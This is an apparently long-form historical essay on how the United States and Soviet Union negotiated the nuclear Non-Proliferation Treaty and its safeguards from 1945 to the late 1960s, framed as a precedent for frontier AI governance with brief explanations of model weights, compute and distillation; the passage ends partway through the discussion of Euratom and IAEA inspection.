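# The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for setting AI norms while few actors lead

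## Nuclear weapons, frontier AI and the first attempts at control, 1945 to 1963

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only five member states may lawfully possess nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, Cold War rivals that held most of the world's nuclear weapons, drafted it together in the 1960s and then sought other states' consent. It is the largest case so far of a founding club, in which a few leading states write the rules first and bring the others in afterwards. The treaty interests researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) because a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, now build the most capable AI systems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The question is whether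 a few leaders can set lasting rules before a dangerous technology spreads, and how far the nuclear case shows that they can.

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 other countries signed it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify, and they promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to detect diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. In return it receives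 a claim to peaceful nuclear technology and a pledge of good-faith negotiations on disarmament, with no deadline. Nearly every country has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons.

### Fissile material and the two kinds of spread

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither can be mined. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium weapon needs. The two are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by a tiny difference in weight, repeatedly, until the share of uranium-235 is high enough. Plutonium comes from reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant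 then dissolves the used fuel and separates out the plutonium.

The knowledge of how to build a bomb did not stay secret for long. The material spread less easily, because making it takes industrial plants that are slow to build and hard to hide. Carl Robichaud, who helps run the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, argued in Asterisk in 2023 that the plants producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium deserve special scrutiny because these materials are the limiting factor in building a bomb. In 1963, American analysts studying photographs found what they took to be China's plutonium works. But such plants also have civilian uses. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a secret estimate for the White House and other departments, said that the plutonium route in its early stages was scarcely distinguishable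 from a purely peaceful programme.

A small nuclear weapons programme cost less than one might guess, at least for a country with an industrial base. The CIA analysts estimated that a minimum programme, producing one or two low-yield weapons a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion, including $40 million to $50 million for materials and plutonium production. A programme producing fifteen to thirty weapons a year would cost $600 million to $700 million before the first test. France, which wanted a force large enough for the Soviet Union to take into account, had spent about $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme by the end of 1962 and was still struggling with its enrichment plant.

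Specialists distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, from vertical proliferation, the growth of existing arsenals. The NPT restricts horizontal proliferation far more tightly than vertical. Robichaud notes in Asterisk that the two superpowers still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

### Frontier AI in outline

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes from year to year. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan a cyberattack, whereas a nuclear warhead has one use. Hatz lists this difference among the main objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

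A trained model consists mostly of its model weights, a file of learned numbers. In training, a computer runs the model on huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to reduce the model's errors. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and the file can be copied like any other.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Developers of other models keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the outputs. Once a developer publishes the weights, it has no practical way to withdraw them.

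Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes large clusters of these chips weeks or months. Because chips are physical objects with a supply chain, several proposals in Hatz's review treat them as the AI counterpart of fissile material.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. A developer asks the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains a new model to give similar ones, without obtaining the stronger model's weights.

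### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

In 1945 only the United States had the bomb, and for about a year its government discussed giving up the monopoly. That November President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow that the United Nations should set up an Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets agreed on one condition, that on security matters the commission would answer to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

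A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, worked out the American proposal on behalf of a committee chaired by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied the central idea, which was that an international Atomic Development Authority would own dangerous plants itself, so inspectors would not have to police them under national control. The committee sent the proposal, later known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, to the Secretary of State in March 1946. The report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

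Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to presidents since the First World War, to present the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the new commission on 14 June, kept the Authority and spelled out its powers. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made fissile material in dangerous quantities, and own what those plants produced. It alone could do research on atomic explosives. Nations could keep research reactors and other harmless activities under licence. This division would have made inspection much simpler, because any dangerous plant not run by the Authority would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to establish what its owner intended.

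Baruch himself added punishment for violations. He reckoned that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for long debate. He therefore wanted penalties fixed in advance, with no great power able to veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the control system was working.

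Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first sign a convention banning the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons and then agree on measures to make sure everyone obeyed it. He also refused any weakening of the veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its programme while American bombs still existed. Gromyko's would have had the United States scrap those bombs before anyone could check on the Soviets.

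The Department of Energy's historians call what followed a debate in name only, in which neither side showed any willingness to move. Stalin's cables from that autumn show a little movement on the Soviet side. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin's permission to propose permanent international inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. The concession was small, since the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system. According to the same account, Stalin probably did not want an agreement at all. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb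 or expected Truman to give up his.

On 31 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. Less than three years later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, earlier than American intelligence had thought possible.

Gromyko's recollection and the date of Stalin's programme both suggest that any plan would have failed, but the terms of this one can't have helped. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to stop while it was behind, and Molotov told the General Assembly that the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping other states from getting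 the bomb. Baruch had told the commission that nobody would have faith in a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, because simple renunciation had failed before. Yet the NPT rests largely on renunciation, and although it adds inspection, it leaves reactors, enrichment plants and stockpiles in national hands.

### Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA

After the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon in 1949 and Britain did so in 1952, secrecy protected much less than before, and American policy shifted from withholding nuclear technology to exporting it. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers contribute fissile material to an international agency for use in medicine, agriculture and electric power. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied other countries with research reactors, fuel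 and training in return for promises to use them peacefully.

Generosity was only part of the motive for the American programme. Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, trace the programme to Soviet propaganda that shamed Washington over its nuclear policy, and to the American wish to keep client states loyal and attract new ones. The Soviet Union responded with a sharing programme of its own. Each superpower then worried that the countries it was helping might use the help to become independent of it. Colgan and Miller argue that this shared worry led the two to cooperate in creating the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and applies safeguards.

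The IAEA began work in 1957 with a small fraction of the powers Baruch had wanted for his Authority. It had no monopoly over dangerous plants, no control of the world's uranium and no penalties that a veto could not block. It could inspect only what a state had agreed to let it inspect.

By 1963, the CIA analysts reported, more than a hundred reactors were running or under construction in states without nuclear weapons. Most were small research reactors, and not all were American. Few could have supplied a bomb programme directly. West Germany's 11, for example, apparently made plutonium only in laboratory quantities. Their larger effect was to train people. Suppliers at this date usually required safeguards as a condition of sale and did the inspecting themselves. How well the safeguards worked depended on what the buyer still needed from the supplier. Two of the three large power reactors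 that Italy was building could run only on enriched uranium, which it could buy only under safeguards, so the analysts ruled them out as sources for a weapon. The third used natural uranium and could have supplied material for one.

India was the more worrying case. It had a Canadian-built reactor that could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. The reactor was under safeguards because it used American heavy water, the liquid that slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. India would soon produce its own heavy water and have its own uranium. The analysts therefore thought it could be free of outside controls in about two years and explode a device two or three years after that, if its government chose to.

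### The forecasts of 1963 and what happened

American intelligence agencies started making regular estimates of nuclear spread in 1957. In the first, they named up to ten countries with the potential to make weapons on a limited scale and treated further spread over the next decade as nearly certain (reproduced in the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, 2005). France became the fourth nuclear power when it tested a bomb in February 1960. In March, Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to make nuclear weapons had yet resisted the temptation.

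On 12 February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, sent President John F. Kennedy a secret memorandum about the spread of nuclear weapons (Lavoy, *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, 2004). McNamara thought eight more states might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow soon afterwards, because the cost of a weapons programme might fall "by a factor of 2 to 5 times."

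Kennedy took the warning to the public five weeks later. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, a reporter asked Kennedy (1963) whether he still had any hope of a ban on nuclear tests. He said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the bomb. He was arguing for a treaty at the time, but later writers often quote these figures as a plain prediction, without his condition. His larger figures also exceeded McNamara's list, which would have added eight states to the existing four. The rest had to come from the expected fall in costs.

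The CIA estimate of June 1963 was less alarming. It also listed eight candidates, and Lavoy, working from a censored copy, presumed that they were McNamara's eight, but the fuller text has Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa. The analysts believed that, of the eight, only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try. They did not expect widespread proliferation within ten years.

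| Candidate | On McNamara's list | On the CIA's list | Motivation, in McNamara's table | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | yes | yes | high | tested in 1964 |
| Israel | yes | yes | moderate to high | built a bomb in 1967 |
| India | yes | yes | low, but depends on China | tested in 1974 |
| South Africa | yes | no | not rated | built six weapons, then dismantled them |
| West Germany | yes | yes | moderate | no weapon |
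| Sweden | yes | yes | unclear | no weapon, after covert research |
| Japan | yes | yes | very low, but depends on China | no weapon |
| Australia | yes | no | low | no weapon |
| Canada | no | yes | very low | no weapon |
| Italy | no | yes | low | no weapon |

In 1973, the last year of McNamara's forecast, there were six nuclear powers rather than the twelve his list implied. Today there are nine: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Neither Pakistan nor North Korea was on either list of eight.

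The CIA estimate is a good reason not to credit the treaty with the difference between 25 nuclear states and nine, because the agency's analysts expected little spread five years before there was a treaty to prevent it. They thought political determination would matter more than wealth or technical skill, and the table supports this. After China, whose programme was already under way, Canada was the candidate closest to a bomb. It could have tested one within one or two years of deciding to build it, but it never decided to. The analysts did see a danger in civilian programmes, which were bringing more countries to the point where only their own restraint kept them from building a bomb. If that restraint gave way, the number of nuclear states could rise quickly.

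On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which gave Kennedy only part of the ban he wanted because it left underground testing legal. The CIA analysts had already predicted that China would almost certainly refuse to sign a direct agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that France and Israel would probably refuse too, but that its existence would still strengthen opponents of the bomb in other countries. They doubted that Moscow would agree to one on terms the West could accept, because the Soviets insisted on keeping West Germany out of any shared NATO nuclear force.

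## How two rivals agreed on a joint draft, 1958 to 1967

### The Irish resolutions

Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and belonged to neither Cold War alliance, proposed a separate treaty to stop such weapons from spreading. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, first raised the idea in a draft resolution at the UN General Assembly in 1958. He withdrew it for lack of support, then submitted new versions in 1959, 1960 and 1961. According to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a once-secret official history, the United States feared that such a treaty would interfere with NATO's nuclear defences or that the Soviet Union would evade it. It reluctantly backed the 1959 resolution but withheld its support in 1960, when Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway broke with most of NATO and voted in favour alongside the Soviet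 Union.

The 1961 version passed unanimously. It called for an agreement in which nuclear states would promise not to give non-nuclear states control of nuclear weapons or the information needed to make them. Non-nuclear states would promise not to make the weapons or acquire control of them. Articles I and II of the NPT grew out of these promises.

Both superpowers could vote for the text because they understood "control" differently. To the Americans it meant the power to fire the weapons, so they could station them on allied territory, or even put them into a shared NATO force, as long as they kept that power. The Soviets were thinking of West Germany and objected to anything that brought its soldiers near a nuclear weapon.

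### The multilateral force

The first American nuclear weapons for NATO's defence reached Europe in 1954, to counter larger Soviet conventional forces. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made Europeans doubt that an American president would defend them once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. That December, NATO agreed to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe. Allies could own the aircraft, artillery and missiles, while the United States kept custody of the warheads until its president released them for use in war. Several governments still considered building their own bombs, and both superpowers worried most about a West German bomb.

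In December 1960, the United States proposed a multilateral nuclear force to NATO. It first planned to give the alliance five submarines armed with Polaris nuclear missiles, but Kennedy switched to surface ships in 1963. Each crew would include sailors from several countries and serve under NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American. The American president would control the missiles through coded locks. Alberque (2017) explains in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* that the planners meant the force to prevent proliferation by giving West Germany a larger say in nuclear decisions and removing its reason for wanting a national arsenal.

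Soviet leaders saw the same ships as the start of a West German arsenal. In April 1963 Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, described how this might happen. The force's members would at first decide unanimously, which gave the Americans a veto, but West Germany would then press for majority voting and the veto would disappear. The fear had some basis in American policy, because the United States wanted the force's charter to include a "European clause" under which members could reconsider the veto if Western Europe ever united politically. The coded locks did not reassure the Soviets either. In December 1964 Gromyko, by now foreign minister, told the American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, that locks and technical devices were subordinate to policy, so his country could not rely on them for its security.

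Memories of the war and remarks from Bonn heightened these concerns. Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* cites a 1964 statement in which the Soviet news agency TASS quoted Franz Josef Strauss, a former West German defence minister, calling nuclear weapons the "decisive criterion of sovereignty". The Soviet Union had never let its allies share control of its weapons, and it wanted NATO to follow the same practice.

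Those allies also limited what Moscow could concede. In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact that he would tolerate NATO's nuclear sharing if a treaty constrained West Germany. Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, objected fiercely and demanded an explicit ban on multilateral forces, and East Germany supported him. Within weeks Gromyko told Kennedy that the Soviet Union would sign a treaty only if the Americans dropped their plan for a multilateral force.

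Washington therefore could not satisfy both West Germany and the Soviet Union. The West German foreign minister said his country could promise not to acquire nuclear weapons only after the multilateral force existed, while Moscow would not accept a treaty that allowed such a force. The Americans put the force first for the time being, and in April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson decided to try to finish negotiating it by the end of the year.

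### China's test and the Gilpatric Committee

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which produced nearly all the government's arms control proposals, had warned in August that the test would push other states towards the bomb. It thought the United States might soon face ten nuclear powers, and later twenty. The agency's director, William Foster, wanted a treaty urgently.

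Some of his colleagues weren't sure that the United States should oppose every new nuclear power. A committee on India's position considered and rejected helping India build nuclear weapons. On 23 November Rusk asked why the United States should have to be the one to use nuclear weapons against China, and suggested that it might sometimes be desirable for Japan and India to have their own. McNamara doubted that either would ever have an adequate deterrent. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the United States had to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons because it would lose control under any other policy.

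Two days later Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, to advise him on the question. It reported in January 1965. According to Selezneva, the committee urged the government to conclude a non-proliferation treaty and open talks with the Soviet Union on reducing strategic arms. Policy did not change at once, but many of the committee's recommendations later guided it.

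Johnson was already backing away from the multilateral force. In December 1964 he had ordered officials to stop pressing allies to accept it, and he leaked the secret order to a newspaper so that the Soviets would learn of it. Some of his officials went on promoting the force. In April 1965 Foster wrote that the United States might end up with neither the force nor a treaty, because the force might never come into being and there could be no treaty as long as American negotiators had to defend it.

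A few weeks later, McNamara proposed a substitute, a committee in which NATO's defence ministers would discuss nuclear planning. American officials called this the "software" solution, in contrast to the "hardware" of shared ships and missiles. It would give West Germany a say in the planning without part-ownership of a weapon.

### Who was in the room, and the two drafts of 1965

In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create the Eighteen-Nation Committee, the disarmament conference in Geneva where the treaty took shape, and their delegates chaired it jointly. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had five seats each. The other eight went to non-aligned countries: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt).

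Only seventeen delegations came, because France left its seat empty. President Charles de Gaulle regarded the committee as a propaganda exercise and wanted direct talks among the nuclear powers. China had no seat in Geneva or at the United Nations, where Taiwan's government held the Chinese seat. West Germany, the country the two superpowers argued about most, was not a member of the committee.

China's absence could have ended the project. West Germany insisted that China join any treaty, and Rusk wondered whether the Senate would approve one without it. Foster's agency replied that China would almost certainly refuse, so requiring it to join would make any treaty impossible. Gromyko had already said in September 1963 that an agreement would be worth having without China or France. The two governments went ahead without requiring either country to join.

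Before presenting a draft, the United States had to deal with Britain, which had written its own. The British draft would have banned the transfer of control of nuclear weapons to any "association of States", which ruled out a European force that could outvote its nuclear members. The United States wanted to keep that possibility open, mainly for West Germany's sake. The two allies agreed to present the American wording and to disagree about it openly.

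The United States submitted its draft on 17 August 1965. Nuclear states would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "into the national control of any non-nuclear State", whether directly or through an alliance. They would also promise not to increase the number of states and organisations with independent power to use such weapons. The word "national" allowed the multilateral force, since no single country would control it. A European federation could also have had nuclear weapons if Britain or France merged its arsenal into the federation, because the number of nuclear powers would stay the same.

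The Soviet draft followed on 24 September. It would have banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to both single states and groups of states, and denied states without them any right "to participate in the ownership, control or use" of such weapons. It would also have barred nuclear states from giving weapons, or control over where the weapons were placed, to a non-nuclear ally's troops, even if those troops were under an alliance's command.

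Spurgeon Keeny, of the White House national security staff, thought the Soviet text would ban NATO's existing arrangements as well as the multilateral force. He wrote in October that the Soviets might drop the words that threatened those arrangements if the Americans gave up the force. The two sides reached a settlement close to this fourteen months later.

In November the General Assembly set aside rival American and Soviet resolutions and adopted one by the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee. It called for a treaty without "loop-holes". Both superpowers voted for it, and each then quoted the phrase in arguing against the other.

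### From public speeches to private talks

In the first half of 1966, the Geneva committee made almost no progress on the central question. In March the Americans offered amendments that defined control as the ability to fire a nuclear weapon without a simultaneous decision by an existing nuclear-weapon state. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, answered that this would forbid only the last stage of proliferation, since a state could still own weapons and have them at its disposal.

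That same month, a Soviet diplomat privately told the Americans in Geneva that his government would keep making speeches against NATO's existing arrangements but in the end would not insist on banning them. In June another said, also in private, that Moscow's real concern was West German "physical access" to the weapons.

Rusk took up the phrase and drafted a short treaty that prohibited physical access. His colleagues pointed out that NATO allies already had such access. Allied troops transported American nuclear weapons and attached them to their own aircraft and missiles, under American custody and with the locks in place. Foster had just assured the Geneva committee that allies could do none of these things. According to the U.S. Department of State's history, his statement was inaccurate and a military officer in Washington had drafted it. Rusk's wording would have outlawed the arrangements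 he meant to protect, and he dropped it.

Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, proposed simpler wording at the end of July. He gave Alexei Roshchin, who had replaced Tsarapkin, a sentence in which nuclear-weapon states would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to any non-nuclear-weapon state. The sentence did not mention national control. Fisher presented it as a personal idea, which his government could disown. Roshchin found it inadequate because it did not cover transfers to alliances, but he sent it to Moscow. Fisher concluded that a ban covering alliances might make a treaty possible.

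The Americans protected this channel from the rest of the committee. In July they heard that an Indian draft was circulating among the eight non-aligned members. They warned the governments concerned that a third text would be unfortunate while the United States was seeking a compromise with the Soviets, and the non-aligned project soon faded.

Serious bargaining began in New York on 22 September, when Rusk and Gromyko met during the General Assembly. Gromyko said the Soviet Union would be satisfied if the plans for a NATO force had been abandoned and the treaty banned both direct and indirect transfer. Rusk argued that the two countries couldn't force anyone to sign, but would have far more influence over others once they agreed with each other. They set up a working group of three Americans and three Soviets. The next day the Soviet delegation publicly accused the United States of leaving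 loopholes for West Germany, which angered the Americans but did not stop the talks.

On 24 September Gromyko made two concessions. He said the treaty should state what it prohibited but need not list what it allowed, and that he was not asking for a ban on consultation among allies. Two days later the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, told Johnson in Washington that nobody still expected a hardware solution, provided Germans knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy.

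### The words that settled Articles I and II

The working group agreed on a text on 28 September. It banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to non-nuclear-weapon states "individually or collectively", so a state could not receive them jointly with its allies either. Washington turned it down. Rusk recorded Johnson's objection that the United States could not sign a treaty that committed it to act as if it had no alliance. Alberque writes that the negotiators finished Articles I and II that week, but the official history shows that they needed two more months.

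The solution was to bar nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", a phrase the negotiators had first discussed on 24 September as a way to avoid mentioning alliances. Gromyko rejected it on 10 October because he thought it might still permit a transfer to a group. On 17 November the Soviets adopted the phrase but added words about groups. Eight days later they offered two versions without the addition, and on 5 December Roshchin said that Moscow was ready to work from the first. The Americans had been about to choose the second, but Foster saw little difference between them and recommended accepting the Soviet choice.

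| Date | Proposed by | Key words | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 1965 | United States | no transfer into "national control" | Moscow refused, because a NATO fleet would have been legal |
| 24 September 1965 | Soviet Union | no right "to participate in the ownership, control or use" | Washington refused, because the words threatened existing NATO practice |
| June 1966 | Rusk, within the US government | no "physical access" | Rusk dropped it, because allied troops already had access |
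| 28 September 1966 | joint working group | no transfer "individually or collectively" | Washington refused, because the text singled out alliances |
| 5 December 1966 | Soviet Union, using a phrase from the September talks | no transfer "to any recipient whatsoever" | the negotiators on both sides accepted it |

The phrase "any recipient whatsoever" worked because it ruled out a jointly owned NATO nuclear arsenal without naming NATO or West Germany. An alliance counted as a recipient, so no alliance could own warheads. The ban even covered transfers of finished American weapons to Britain, which American law already forbade. The Soviets in turn gave up the words "participate" and "access", which would have extended the ban to nuclear planning, training and the two-key arrangements.

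In its final form, Article I also forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring control over nuclear weapons or helping any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. In Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive such weapons or control over them, and not to make or otherwise acquire them. The ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so the United States could keep helping Britain with its weapons programme.

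Both articles cover "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. Engineers at the time hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, and American officials had heard hints that India might call a test peaceful. Fisher told the Geneva committee in August 1966 that nobody could distinguish a peaceful device from a bomb. The superpowers agreed on this point, and Roshchin praised the speech to reporters as "thorough, accurate and forceful".

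Each government gave up less than its speeches suggested. Johnson had stopped pushing the multilateral force two years earlier, and Soviet diplomats had been hinting since March that they could accept NATO's existing arrangements. Neither side could easily say so in front of seventeen delegations, the Americans because of West Germany and the Soviets because of Poland and East Germany. In private, they could propose wording and then withdraw it. Even in November, Rusk told Fisher that the whole operation had to be "renounceable by us if need be". Gromyko said in September that he had not told his allies about the talks.

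The bargain also depended on a shared interest. Foster argued that if smaller countries had nuclear weapons, local conflicts would be more likely to draw in the great powers. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. A treaty could address both worries while requiring little of either superpower, since neither had to give up any of its own weapons.

### What stayed permitted

West German leaders wanted to know exactly what the Soviets had understood. In January 1967 their diplomats put twelve detailed questions to Foster. The Americans reduced these to four, wrote out answers, and on 4 April gave the document to their NATO allies, who debated and approved it. Three of the four answers begin with the statement that the treaty "does not deal with" the matter. This follows from Gromyko's principle that the treaty should state only prohibitions.

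The first answer was that the treaty covered bombs and warheads but not the aircraft or missiles that carry them, so the United States could still supply those to allies. The second was that NATO members could plan and consult about nuclear defence as long as nobody transferred nuclear weapons or control over them. NATO had set up a permanent Nuclear Planning Group for this purpose in December 1966, with a seat for West Germany.

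The document stated that American weapons stationed in Europe involved no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", and that the treaty would then no longer apply. Allied pilots could therefore train in peacetime to deliver American bombs that they would receive only in a war. Under the last answer, a new European federation could inherit the nuclear status of Britain or France if it controlled its members' entire defence and the foreign policy that bore on their security, but a looser defence community could not receive warheads.

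Foster gave the questions and answers to Roshchin on 28 April. The legality of NATO's arrangements rests partly on this exchange, so the Soviet response matters. The U.S. Department of State's short narrative, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, records that Moscow did not challenge the interpretations. Alberque adds that Soviet speeches in Geneva stopped mentioning NATO. But Selezneva, who relies on a book by the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev, reports that Moscow firmly replied that it would not be bound by one-sided interpretations, and that the Americans assured Moscow it would not be.

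These accounts are compatible if the Soviet reservation was private. In any case, the United States was seeking Soviet silence more than Soviet consent. Rusk had written in February that the two governments could hardly pretend to have a treaty if they publicly contradicted each other on a crucial point, but that an unchallenged American statement would put the United States in a strong position. Such an understanding lasts only while both sides keep quiet, and in 2014 Russia began accusing NATO at treaty meetings of violating Articles I and II.

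### The identical drafts and the cut-off date

On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations each submitted the same draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Committee. They left Article III, on safeguards, blank rather than wait for the Soviets and America's European allies to agree on who should inspect. The other members could now propose amendments, but the two countries, which chaired the committee, had already settled the central articles.

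The chairmen had also considered who could change the treaty later. The Soviets proposed that an amendment would need the approval of a majority of the members, including every nuclear-weapon state. In late 1966 Foster asked whether India and perhaps other countries close to a bomb should have the same veto. Roshchin said no, and Foster somewhat reluctantly accepted the Soviet clause, along with the review conference that the Americans wanted.

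Because the treaty would give two classes of state different duties, it also needed a rule for telling them apart. The American amendments of March 1966 had defined control by reference to an existing nuclear-weapon state, which the British pointed out was circular. One suggestion was to count any state with an independent power to fire nuclear weapons as a nuclear-weapon state, but then a country could have joined the privileged class by building a bomb.

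The treaty instead limits nuclear-weapon status to states that had set off a nuclear explosion before 1 January 1967. When the August drafts appeared, that date had passed almost eight months earlier, so no government could rush a test to qualify. India and Israel could therefore have joined only as non-nuclear-weapon states. France and China qualified, though they had taken no part in the negotiations and had not agreed to sign.

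## How inspection was agreed, 1965 to 1972

Article III, left blank in the drafts of August 1967, was to specify who would inspect and what they could inspect. Walker (2020), who edited a selection of British documents on the negotiations, counts the future role of IAEA safeguards among the issues that gave Britain the most trouble. The United States and the Soviet Union needed another five months to agree on the article, and the IAEA's members then took until 1971 to settle the detailed rules.

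### What an inspector could check

The promise not to transfer nuclear weapons is much harder to verify than the promise not to make them. George Bunn, general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and one of the negotiators, used China as an example in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006). If the treaty had existed before the Chinese test of 1964, he asked, how could inspectors have known that the Soviet Union had not secretly given China weapon designs or fissile material? They would have had to search the Soviet weapons complex, and the Soviet government refused inspection even of its civilian plants. The NPT therefore provides no inspection to check that nuclear-weapon states keep the promise in Article I not to transfer weapons.

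A state that builds its own bomb needs fissile material. Inspectors can visit the plants that handle this material and measure what is there. If all of a country's known material is still in civilian use, none of it is in a weapon.

Two organisations already carried out nuclear inspections. The IAEA inspected reactors that governments had opened to it. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, inspected the civilian plants of its six members: France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Euratom also owned all the fissile material its members used for peaceful purposes. At four of its facilities, even host-country officials needed Euratom's consent to inspect.

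### A weak article in 1965 and none in 1966

Under Article III of the American draft of August 1965, every party would only "cooperate in facilitating" the use of IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards". Foster admitted to the Geneva committee that the article contained no precise obligations. The American delegation had wanted to make safeguards compulsory for non-nuclear states. According to the U.S. Department of State's history, the allies thought those states would reject such a rule as discriminatory, and Washington weakened the text.

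Early in 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission and influential members of Congress pressed for something stronger. American officials drafted an article requiring non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, and planned to submit it on 5 April. Italy objected that this was discriminatory. Canada wanted the same rule for nuclear-weapon states, which Britain refused because inspectors might learn about its military programme. McNamara favoured a stronger article but did not want to lose the treaty over it, and the Americans never submitted it. Bunn attributes the omission to the deadlock with Euratom countries, but the official history shows that Canada and Britain also contributed.

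### Bookkeepers and auditors

By April 1967, according to the Wilson Center (1967), the Soviet Union insisted that the treaty's inspection article mention only the IAEA. It wanted IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, which would count as a nuclear-weapon state. Soviet diplomats called Euratom's system "self-inspection" because West Germany's closest partners would be checking West Germany's compliance.

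West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens, in their plants. They also complained that France, their partner and commercial competitor, would escape inspection. Bunn adds that both countries had doubts about giving up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. Belgium and the Netherlands were more willing, so the Americans could not get a common position from Euratom.

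Fisher, Foster's deputy, proposed a division of labour in which Euratom's inspectors would act like a firm's own bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants, who periodically check that the bookkeepers' work is sound. When the Americans put the idea to experts from Euratom countries, some were interested and others opposed it.

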